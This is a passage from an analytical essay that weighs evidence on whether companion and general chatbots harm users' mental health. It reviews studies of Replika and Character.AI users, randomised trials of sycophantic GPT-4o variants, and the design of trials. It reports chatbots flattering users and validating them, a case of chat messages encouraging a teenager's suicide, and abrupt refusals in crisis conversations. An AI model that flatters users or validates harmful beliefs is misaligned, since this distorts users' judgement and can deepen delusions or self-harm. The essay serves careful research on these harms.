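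They did the same for people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and for people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa. A third comparison group had posted about films or cute animals but never about AI, so the researchers gave its members made-up starting dates. They then matched the groups on how much people posted, which words they used and how much distress they had expressed beforehand. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

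Software classified each post by whether it expressed loneliness, depression, suicidal thoughts and so on. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the relative difference between Replika users and the matched group. The second is the difference-in-differences estimate, read as percentage points of a person's posts.

| Posts expressing | Compared with users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | Compared with users of voice assistants | Compared with people who did not post about AI |
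|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91%; +0.58 | +106%; +0.58 | +63%; +0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52%; +1.39 | +28%; +0.95 | +38%; +0.61 |
| Depression | +6%; +1.28 | −5% (not significant); +1.83 | +15%; +1.67 |

The doubling of loneliness amounts to six extra lonely posts in every thousand. The increase in suicidal expression is more worrying, since it appears in every comparison by both methods. The two methods give conflicting results on whether Replika users did worse than voice assistant users on depression. Replika users also wrote more about other people, which Yuan and colleagues count as a good sign.

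The results also include how much each group changed. If these figures are proportions, expressions of loneliness rose by only 3 percent among Replika users and fell by 30 to 47 percent in the comparison groups, so most of the apparent harm would come from other people becoming less lonely. The matching may have caused this. Someone who rarely writes about loneliness but had one miserable autumn looks like a typical Replika user in the data. When her loneliness falls back to its usual level the following year, Replika looks harmful by comparison even if it had no effect.

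A more basic weakness is that these people chose for themselves when to start using Replika, and they may well have chosen a bad moment. As part of the same research, Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 American adults who used companion apps, and many had first turned to one when they were lonely, working remotely or short of other support. As in the study of Character.AI users, a break-up could lead to both the chatbot use and the loneliness. The researchers checked for parallel trends in graphs of the year before and saw no systematic divergence. But smoothed averages over a year could easily hide the effect of a break-up a few weeks before each person started, especially if only some users had one.

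The starting date is also uncertain, because people may first post in a Replika forum months after their first conversation with Replika. In February 2023, near the start of the study period, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning, which upset many users. Anyone whose first post was a complaint about this would count as having just started using Replika, although they were reacting to the loss of a feature.

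The interviews are more useful for suggesting how harm or benefit might arise. One man rehearsed a difficult conversation with a friend by talking to a chatbot. Another participant no longer saw the need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." Both accounts are believable, but interviews with 18 volunteers can't show which is more common. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation. The design is stronger than a single survey because it follows the same people over time, but weaker than a study of an event that users didn't choose.

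### Thirty changes that users did not choose

Do and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, searched for such events and found 30 between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended people's relationships with a chatbot. In 11 cases, a service, character or model disappeared. Seven others limited how much people could talk or how much history they could keep, and five limited what they could talk about. The rest were four model changes, one removed feature and two cases in which an app stopped being available on one kind of device.

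Not all of these changes are good natural experiments, even though users had no say in them. Do and colleagues attribute 15 of the 30 to safety or compliance with laws and other organisations' rules. If a company restricts an app because its users are coming to harm, their distress may already have been rising. The 11 changes with commercial causes are more promising. Embodied, which made a companion robot called Moxie for children aged five to ten, closed after a funding round collapsed, and the investors presumably withdrew for reasons unrelated to how the children were doing.

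For 19 of the events, the researchers could identify a starting date and enough Reddit posts to analyse. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They classified these with much the same software as Yuan and colleagues, and fitted an interrupted time series. In outline, the model for each day is

expected distress = baseline + trend + background + jump + change in trend.

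The background comes from forums about films, mental health and Alexa, which should reflect events such as a frightening week of news. The jump begins on the day of the change. The model estimates all 19 events together, so the estimate for an event with few posts also draws on data from the others.

For an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1 percent (95 percent interval 0.3 to 20.6) and the odds for stress by 5.8 percent (0.2 to 11.9). The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5 percent, but the interval (−1.2 to 25.3) includes zero. Do and colleagues kept this result because their rule limits how often a reported effect has the wrong sign, and by that rule an increase was much more likely than a decrease. It is still the least certain of the three results and the one people are most likely to quote. Do and colleagues found no average jump in loneliness or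 depression.

Changes seemed worse when they cut off something people used to maintain the relationship. The odds of suicidal expression were 46 percent higher with such changes, but the interval runs from about 10 to 91 percent. With only 19 events, a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference. People also expressed more loneliness when the company offered them no help with the transition, such as a way to export their conversations.

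### What the software counts

These results depend on software that recognises words and short phrases. The classifier for suicidal expression was trained on posts from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and it was right about 90 percent of the time in tests. But few posts express suicidal thoughts, so most of the posts it flags may be mistakes. OpenAI's counts of users in distress could have the same problem.

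Suppose a company removes a popular character and people write that it "killed" her or that they have "lost" her. If this language leads the software to flag 11 percent of innocent posts instead of 10 percent, the odds of a post being flagged will rise by about 10 percent, even though nobody has become suicidal. That increase is nearly as large as the one Do and colleagues report.

The people who post also change. After an unpopular update, thousands of users who normally only read a forum may post for the first time. If 2 percent of the usual 1,000 daily posts express distress, and people who have always been a little gloomier add another 1,000 posts, 3 percent of which express distress, the overall share rises to 2.5 percent. Later, as the angriest users leave for another app, distress in the forum will seem to fade even if those users feel no better. Do and colleagues found that the increase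 in stress diminished over the two weeks, which could be because users recovered or because distressed users left.

The forums about films and Alexa don't solve these problems, because nothing has happened there to complain about. A more informative comparison would be a forum for a television series on the day it was cancelled. The researchers could also follow only people who posted both before and after an event, look at what they wrote in unrelated forums, and have someone read a sample of the flagged posts.

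The list of events also introduces a bias. Except where users lost access entirely, an event qualified only if it had drawn a documented negative reaction. This left out changes that people accepted or welcomed, so the average jump describes the controversial ones. Do and colleagues acknowledge this, and they describe their results as changes in what communities express rather than in any person's mental health. I expect some of the increase is real distress, because it closely matches what users say about their losses, but how much is very uncertain.

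### Losing a chatbot and having one

Even if measured perfectly, people's distress after losing a chatbot would not show whether using it had been bad for them. People grieve when a good friend moves away, and smokers are miserable for a while after they quit, so distress can follow the loss of something good or something harmful. This distress is a harm caused by the removal, and it is consistent with emotional dependence. But the effect of using the chatbot is separate, and could have been good or bad.

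The invented scores below show why. Higher scores mean more distress.

| | Had she never used the app | While using it | Two weeks after losing it | A year after losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app was helping | 10 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| The app was harming | 10 | 13 | 18 | 10 |

Her distress rises by five points in both rows, so a study that stops after two weeks, as Do and colleagues' does, would find the same thing in each. Later, she ends up worse off than when she had the app if it was helping her, and better off if it was harming her. Researchers would therefore need to follow people for months and compare them with similar people who kept the app, since much else changes in a year. Even then, they could miss a lasting harm. For example, her score might stay at 13 if she lost her friends while using the app and never got them back.

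The two effects matter for different decisions. Blocking new sign-ups prevents whatever harm the app does without causing withdrawal, since those people haven't started using it, but any decision to cut off current users also has to take the five-point jump into account. How a company ends access may also affect the size of the jump. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than people who weren't, particularly if they were strongly attached.

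Model changes can, in principle, come closer to showing the effect of exposure, because users keep the same chatbot while its behaviour changes. If an update such as the overly agreeable GPT-4o of April 2025 harmed people, their distress should have risen when it arrived and fallen after it was removed, compared with that of people using other chatbots. But that update lasted only days, leaving little time for harm to develop. Users attached to a chatbot may also grieve when its personality changes. When Character.AI introduced its PipSqueak 2 model, people complained that their characters no longer seemed like themselves.

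### Character.AI shuts out minors

The most promising event for a study of young people began on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then, the company would limit these users to two hours a day and then reduce the limit further.

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that the decision followed a growing number of lawsuits by families of teenagers who had mental health crises or died by suicide after becoming attached to chatbots. The first plaintiff was Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* describes a 14-year-old from Florida who became despondent after losing his phone. His mother saw his despondency as a mix of withdrawal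 and grief. Both the attachment and the loss came before his death, so we cannot separate their effects using his history.

Character.AI planned to identify users under 18 by combining its own software with outside tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that, until the ban took effect, the company would judge users' ages by the type of character they chose to talk to. Minors would still be able to create images and reread old conversations. Garcia called the age-checking plan meaningless unless the company explained how it would work.

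Some people who supported the ban worried about how it would end these relationships. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that children might feel as if a best friend had died. She asked California's public health department to warn parents. The company said it had announced the change widely, consulted experts and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses children's technology, wanted a slower reduction and more help from clinicians.

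Teenagers' accounts differ. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of posts about relying on companion apps, one teenager says the app had helped their mental health and that they could no longer use it. Others wanted sensible limits and protection from sexual material. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares posts by teenagers and parents, found that teenagers mentioned benefits more often. One parent had found messages encouraging suicide in their daughter's chat history. These posts give reasons to expect that the ban did both harm and good, but they can't show which was greater.

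### A study at the eighteenth birthday

The ban would allow a regression discontinuity study. Among people who used Character.AI in October 2025, those just under 18 on 25 November lost open-ended chat, while those just over 18 kept it. Researchers could compare the two groups' depression scores, sleep and time with friends over the following weeks.

The comparison would mostly measure withdrawal, because everyone in the study had been using the app. Someone who was 17 years and 11 months old on 25 November could return to it before Christmas. Only younger people lost access for longer, and they are less similar to the adults. To study exposure, researchers could instead look at teenagers who had never used the app and became eligible when they turned 18 in 2026. A jump in their distress after that birthday would be better evidence that access itself does harm.

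False ages would weaken either study. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, says that users can easily enter a false date of birth. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, mentions anecdotal reports that young people still get access. If some 17-year-olds keep chatting, the groups differ less in their use, and researchers can correct for this as in the SpicyChat example. Suppose 80 percent of the older group and 30 percent of the younger group are still chatting in December, and the younger group scores one point lower for depression. The estimated effect of continuing to chat is −1 ÷ (0.30 − 0.80), an increase of two points in the depression score.

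That correction requires true ages. A teenager who claimed to be 20 when she signed up would appear in the company's records as an adult. Ages that the company inferred from people's choice of character would be even less suitable, because they depend on how people use the app, which is what is being studied. An unusually large number of accounts with ages just above 18 would be a warning sign that some users had lied. Health registers in some countries contain accurate birth dates, but they don't record who used Character.AI. If only one 17-year-old in twenty used it, an effect of one point on users would average out to 0.05 points across the whole age group.

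Teenagers may also have switched to another chatbot. Alternatives would have been easy to find, since nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion app, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). If half of the teenagers who stopped using Character.AI because of the ban moved to a similar app, the groups' overall chatbot use would differ by 25 points instead of 50, and the estimated effect of use would double to four points. A researcher who ignored switching could still measure the effect of the ban but could badly underestimate the effect of chatbot use. For a regulator considering the same ban, the ban's effect with switching included is the more useful figure.

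Many other things change at 18, including legal rights and, for many people, school and home. Researchers could allow for these by also measuring the gap between 17- and 18-year-olds before the ban. If the older group scored 0.4 points higher for depression in late 2024 and 1.0 points higher after the ban, the extra 0.6 points would be the estimated effect of the ban. This removes only the differences between the age groups that were the same in both years. Character.AI already gave teenagers a more restricted version before the ban, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced a separate ChatGPT for Teens, described in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Some countries are also changing age limits on social media, though at younger ages.

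The study could reveal very little about suicide. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10 percent of whom gave an age under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. If there were 2 million minors, spread evenly between the ages of 13 and 17, about 100,000 would have been within three months of turning 18. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, two or three of them would die by suicide in the next three months even if the ban had no effect. If the ban doubled or halved that number, researchers could not reliably distinguish the change from chance. They would have to rely on more common outcomes, such as depression scores, which may not change in step with suicides.

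Usage records may also become harder to obtain. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is trying to sell all or most of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the service closed, adults would lose access too, and for a commercial reason. This would create a new natural experiment without the complications of turning 18, but researchers would need to survey users before the closure.

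Outages and national blocks also avoid the birthday problem. Server failures are almost entirely unrelated to users' moods, but most last only hours, so they can show who misses a chatbot but not whether those people are better off without it. A national block can last longer. In spring 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after a dispute with the country's privacy regulator, so researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries. They would have to allow for Italians who got round the block by disguising their location, since those were probably the people who relied on ChatGPT most.

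## What can randomised trials settle, and how long would they take?

Researchers can test how a chatbot affects people by building two versions and randomly assigning people to use one or the other, without waiting for a ban or an outage. Sycophancy suits this method because a few lines of instructions can make a model more or less agreeable. Several teams have now tested the effects of sycophancy on thousands of people.

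### A chatbot that takes your side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two of the experiments used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and included only posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

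That chatbot was GPT-4o, according to an October 2025 preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Half of the participants talked to a version instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half talked to a version with the opposite instructions. The table gives the effect of the approving version relative to the critical one.

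| Outcome | Imagined quarrel (two experiments) | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right (1–7) | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends (1–7) | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity (0–7) | +0.61 and +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to ask the same adviser again (1–7) | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |

None of these differences is likely to be due to chance, and random assignment rules out the participants' loneliness or personality as the cause. The effects on judgement were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they had already made up their minds. Approval also changed what people wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received approval, 50 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had received criticism.

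These experiments show that a chatbot's stance can change how people judge a conflict a few minutes later. They don't show how much of the change comes from sycophancy, because they had no neutral chatbot. For example, a woman might otherwise rate herself 4 out of 7 for being in the right. If approval moves her to 4.2 and condemnation moves her to 3.2, flattery accounts for only a fifth of the one-point gap. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so if the critical chatbot talked a blameless participant into apologising, that would count as a good result.

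### Sycophantic compared with what?

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did build a neutral chatbot for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, using a second model to remove validating language from the first one's replies. In one experiment, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic version blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. Cheng and colleagues measured something slightly different from blame, but this result makes me suspect that a good part of the gap they found came from their critical chatbot.

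The same team ran the longest of these trials. For three weeks in early 2026, 1,364 American adults either had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had no assigned chatbot. The researchers had named four main outcomes in advance. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one had no significant effect on intellectual humility, how well people felt others understood them, or whether they rated themselves above average. But it narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask the chatbot, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

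People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with others. This was an exploratory outcome, so the finding needs to be replicated. The researchers also chose situations in which agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, which made the study more likely to find harm.

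A regulator may care more about how a sycophantic chatbot compares with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this in March 2026 with 1,510 American adults and two models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o. Each participant made ten decisions, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how much to invest in a fund. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and were then randomly assigned to decide alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to boost their confidence in their leaning.

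The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. But on average, the chatbot moved people away from their leanings. The difference in choices between people leaning opposite ways shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that this difference would grow. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect but did not reverse it.

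This is probably because the chatbot gave people useful information as well as agreeing with them. On questions with a correct answer, people who had talked to it were more accurate. In an experiment by Batista and Griffiths (2026), people had to discover a hidden rule, and a popular chatbot's default behaviour raised their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. Whether a sycophantic chatbot does harm may therefore depend on how much it tells people that they don't already know. A man convinced that his neighbours are spying on him supplies most of the facts in the conversation himself, so an experiment on how people divide $3 does little to reassure me about cases like his.

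The trials' results also seem to conflict on whether people like sycophancy. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But the ordinary chatbot in their trial was already agreeable, so people may like some flattery but tire of too much.

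### An intention to return is not dependence

The title of Cheng and colleagues' paper mentions dependence, but no participant had time to become dependent. The researchers asked how likely people were to use the model again for similar questions, but people also intend to return to good services they don't depend on. One conversation can't reveal signs of dependence such as distress at separation or loss of control.

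An intention to return is only a surrogate outcome. Researchers use surrogates because they are quicker and cheaper to study than the harm itself. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, give two conditions for trusting a surrogate. People with more of the surrogate must tend to have more of the real outcome, and across trials, treatments that change the surrogate more must also change the real outcome more. On the evidence of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, blood pressure meets both conditions well for drugs that lower it.

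Heart medicine also has the best-known case of a treatment improving a warning sign but not survival. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). The review *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* recounts that these extra deaths occurred even though the drugs appeared to suppress the extra beats.

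The extra heartbeats predicted death, so they met the first condition, but they failed the second. Nobody has shown that an intention to return to a chatbot meets either condition. To test the second, researchers would need perhaps a dozen trials of different chatbot designs, measuring intention on the first day and loss of control six months later. If the designs that raised intention most also caused the most loss of control, later trials could rely on the first-day measure. Kirk and colleagues' trial of relationship-seeking models could be a start, but it followed people for only four weeks.

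One study already suggests that the quick measures can mislead. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this can damage relationships and well-being. Both banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their intention to return to it, but neither detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A company that tracked only trust and intention to return would conclude that its label worked.

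Both sycophancy warnings could still have a modest effect on how right people felt. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a label as ineffective if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more, but the confidence intervals for this outcome extend to about 0.2. Even an improvement of that size would be small next to the effect in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, which was about 0.6 standard deviations, judging from its confidence interval.

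Delusions are even further from what these trials measured. A delusion is a fixed belief that a person holds against the evidence, and measuring a chatbot's validating replies doesn't show whether users develop one. The evidence linking the two comes from case reports and from simulations such as *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). In that model, a simulated user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. With a sycophantic chatbot, some users become nearly certain of something false, which very rarely happens with an impartial one. This shows that the mechanism is coherent, but human studies are needed to find out how often it operates in people.

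### How many people would a trial need?

A trial could avoid surrogates by counting the harm itself. For suicide, this takes an enormous number of people. Let p₁ be the yearly risk in one arm of the trial and p₂ the risk in the other. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which limits false alarms. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80 percent power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The square brackets contain the variation due to chance, and the last term is the difference the trial is designed to detect.

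About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a chatbot doubled that to 28, then p₁ = 0.00014 and p₂ = 0.00028, and by the formula a trial would need to follow about 168,000 people per arm for a year. Researchers would expect about 47 deaths in the chatbot arm and 24 in the other. The table applies the same formula to other cases, with an invented rate for depression.

| What the trial looks for | Yearly risk in each arm | People per arm |
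|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk doubles | 14 and 28 per 100,000 | 168,000 |
| Suicide risk rises by 10 percent | 14 and 15.4 per 100,000 | 12 million |
| Suicide risk doubles in a group at ten times the usual risk | 140 and 280 per 100,000 | 17,000 |
| Depression rises by 10 percent | 20 and 22 percent | 6,500 |

A trial to detect a 10 percent rise needs so many people because the difference is a tenth as large as for a doubling, and the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Such a rise would still mean thousands more deaths a year among ChatGPT's users.

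Real trials would need to be larger, because people don't always use the chatbot researchers assign them. If half of the people assigned to the riskier chatbot hardly used it, the rate in that arm would be 21 per 100,000 instead of 28, and the trial would need about 560,000 people per arm. If participants also switched to other chatbots, the trial would need even more people.

Enrolling more people can partly make up for a shorter trial. Two million people per arm followed for one month would produce about as many deaths as 168,000 followed for a year. But the shorter trial would detect only harms that appear within a month, and delusions or dependence may take longer to develop. Enrolling people at high risk reduces both the time and the number of participants needed, but it means experimenting on the people whom a mistake would hurt most.

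No university team could afford the full trial of 336,000 people. Ibrahim and colleagues paid their participants about $12 an hour, and at that rate one hour of conversation per person would cost about $4 million. Their three-week trial was far too small to detect any effect on suicide, since about 0.01 suicide deaths would be expected among its 1,364 participants.

### What researchers may assign

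Researchers may not test a chatbot suspected of encouraging suicide by giving it to suicidal people and counting the deaths. Ethics committees generally require researchers to be uncertain which arm of a trial will do better, and to keep foreseeable risks low. Cheng and colleagues therefore asked about fairly minor conflicts, and afterwards told participants that the chatbot's stance had been part of the experiment and not a real judgement of them.

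But if the suspected cause of harm is already in a product, researchers can randomise its removal. A company could give half of its new users a less sycophantic default and the other half the current one. It could also randomise reminders to take a break, or different ways of referring people in crisis to human help. Nobody would get anything riskier than the product they would have had anyway. New users are better subjects than existing ones, because a change of default may not undo harm that has already happened.

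The current version must still be defensible. If a company has good reason to think that its default is dangerous, it should change the default for everyone. If it can't switch everyone at once, it can randomise the order. Users who get the change in March can then be compared with those who get it in June, when the rollout ends. This comparison lasts only three months.

Safeguards can do harm too, so it is often uncertain whether they help overall. Many chatbots respond to talk of suicide by refusing to continue. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, liken this to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. They point out that patients whose therapy ends early tend to do worse, though this doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal is harmful. A trial could compare an abrupt refusal with a reply that continues the conversation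 while directing the person to a crisis line. Morrin and colleagues propose supervised experiments of this kind, including some that vary how sycophantic the chatbot is.

Any such trial would need an independent committee that can see the results as they arrive and stop the trial if necessary. Monitoring of this kind led the heart trial to end its encainide and flecainide arms early.

### The experiments companies already run

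Software companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare what the users do. OpenAI did this before releasing the overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025, and reported that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The random assignment worked, but the company relied on users' approval as a surrogate outcome, which is an especially poor choice when a model's fault is telling people what they want to hear.

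A company as large as OpenAI could easily find enough participants. Conlon and Schwardmann note that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Detecting a doubling of suicide risk would take 336,000 people, about one in 2,700 of those users, and even detecting a 10 percent rise would take 24 million, less than 3 percent of them. A trial on depression would need only 13,000 people who agreed to fill in an occasional questionnaire, and it could produce a result within months.

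The effects a trial can measure also depend on whether it randomises sessions or users. If a company randomises break reminders by session, the same person will get them on some evenings and not on others, so the trial can't show whether reminders help people sleep better or see more of their friends. To find that out, the company would have to randomise users and keep each of them in the same group for months.

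When a company says that nobody has shown its chatbot to be harmful, the evidence is lacking partly because the company hasn't run a randomised trial. Some of the wait is therefore a choice, though whether the answer would be worth the delay depends on what happens to users in the meantime. Outsiders would also have reason to doubt a company's account of its own trial. The company could reduce that doubt by publishing the protocol before the trial starts, letting independent researchers analyse the data, and committing to release the result whatever it is.

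### Consent, records and retired models

Users may accept that a company tests different versions of its product under its terms of service, but it should ask for their specific consent before studying their mental health. Some will refuse, perhaps including the most suspicious and the most unwell. If the trial randomises people after they agree, the comparison between the arms is still fair, but the result may not apply to those who refused. Teenagers would usually also need a parent's permission, which would exclude those who hide their companion app from their parents.

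Telling participants the purpose of a trial can also affect its results, because someone who knows that it is about flattery may discount the chatbot's compliments. Cheng and colleagues explained the purpose only afterwards, which is reasonable for a twenty-minute study of old quarrels but much harder to justify for a year-long study of people at risk.

The most serious practical problem is that companies don't know what happens to their users. Someone who stops logging in may have recovered, moved to another chatbot or died, and all three look the same in the company's data. A trial that measures suicide or psychosis must therefore link its data to health and death records. Morrin and colleagues recommend that users consent to donate transcripts, and that researchers connect these to hospital admissions, changes in medication and episodes of self-harm. Conversations with a chatbot can be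 as private as medical notes, so they also want researchers to store names separately, collect as little data as possible and analyse it in a secure setting. The link would be easiest to build in countries with national health registers.

A company may withdraw a model before a trial of it ends. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o between January and April 2026, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

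Researchers can partly avoid this by randomising a policy instead of a model. One group could get whatever model is current, unmodified, and the other could get the same model with a fixed limit on how often it endorses users' claims without grounds. When the company releases a new model, both groups would move to it on the same day, and the company would adjust the second group's version until it met the limit. The trial would estimate the effect of the limit across a year of models. Such a limit is also closer to what a regulator could require, since a rule about GPT-4o would have stopped applying once that model was retired.

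## How should conflicting kinds of evidence be combined?

Epidemiologists developed many of their rules for weighing mixed evidence during the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. Scientists could not assign teenagers to smoke for forty years, so they had to judge from death statistics, interviews with patients, studies that followed healthy people, autopsies and animal experiments, which did not all agree. The evidence on chatbots is also mixed. Surveys find more depression among frequent users, the emulated trial finds no clear change, case reports describe delusions, and randomised experiments find effects on trust and attachment.

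### How the smoking dispute ended

In 1961, four American health organisations asked President Kennedy to act on smoking. The Surgeon General, Luther Terry, decided that a committee of ten scientists should review the evidence first. The ten came from a list of about 150 people who had taken no public position. The tobacco industry's institute, among others, could strike any name from the list (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006, *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*). The committee's 1964 report set out five criteria (consistency, strength, specificity, timing and coherence) and concluded that smoking caused cancer of the lung and larynx in men.

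The committee reached this verdict despite some contrary evidence. Tobacco tar had not produced lung tumours in most animal experiments, and two studies by the American Tobacco Company had found no extra deaths among its workers, who smoked heavily. The committee rejected the company's studies as badly flawed because they compared workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and lacked records of how much each worker smoked.

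R. A. Fisher's theory that an inherited trait caused both smoking and lung cancer failed largely because of national statistics, according to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*. Lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, and a population's genes don't change that fast. National trends are usually weak evidence because so much else changes at the same time, but they were strong evidence against Fisher's theory. A study of identical twins in which only one twin smoked was a more direct test, but it did not appear until 1996.

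The committees' high standard also led them to miss a real cause. By 1982, 16 of 18 studies had found more bladder cancer among smokers, a slightly higher share than the 14 of 17 that had persuaded the 1964 committee about cancer of the larynx. But the pooled odds ratio for bladder cancer was only about 2, and the Surgeon General's 1982 report did not call smoking a cause. Later research clearly showed that it is. In the cases that Parascandola and colleagues examined, no association with an odds ratio below 3 was judged causal. By that standard, the January 2026 survey's odds ratio of 1.29 for daily AI use and depression would have been too low to be judged causal, even if AI use did cause depression.

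### Hill's nine viewpoints

Bradford Hill gave a fuller account of how to judge such evidence in his 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*. He described nine viewpoints from which to look at an association before calling it causal.

| Viewpoint | What to ask | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How many times more common is the harm among exposed people? | Daily AI users had about 1.2 times the depression rate of other adults. Smokers had nine to ten times the lung cancer death rate of non-smokers. |
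| Consistency | Do different researchers, places and methods give the same answer? | Studies on several continents find that lonely people use chatbots more, but they disagree about whether use makes people lonelier. |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with this harm and few others? | A delusion built around phrases that a chatbot coined would be more specific than low mood. |
| Temporality | Which came first? | A chat log can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised a false belief. |
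| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? | Loneliness rose with minutes of use in the MIT and OpenAI trial, though participants chose their own minutes. |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | A model trained to please people may endorse their false beliefs. |
| Coherence | Does a causal reading fit what else we know? | If chatbots often caused psychosis, first admissions should have risen since late 2022, especially in the age groups that use chatbots most. |
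| Experiment | Does the harm fall when someone removes the exposure? | Reports of delusions might have fallen after OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable GPT-4o update. |
| Analogy | Does something similar cause a similar harm? | Two isolated people sometimes come to share a delusion, so a person and an agreeable chatbot might too. |

Hill meant these viewpoints to help answer one question: "is there any other way of explaining the set of facts before us". He rejected "hard-and-fast rules of evidence", but researchers have often used the viewpoints as a checklist. For example, *Dietary Glycemic Index and Load and the Risk of Type 2 Diabetes* awards a point for each viewpoint that the evidence satisfies and treats four to six points as moderate confidence in causation.

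That scoring system could easily give a false claim six points out of nine. Suppose chatbots have no effect on depression, but lonely people use them more and later become depressed. Studies in many countries would find the association, use would often come before depression, and the heaviest users would be the most depressed. The claim that chatbots cause depression would also be plausible, fit what we know about isolation, and resemble common worries about social media.

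Hill wrote that none of his nine viewpoints on causation was indispensable. His sentence contains no exception for timing, although *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* (Leija-Martinez, Ensaldo-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) reports that he made one. Later epidemiologists were right to add the exception. An effect can't come before its cause, so timing can rule out a causal claim on its own, which no other viewpoint can do.

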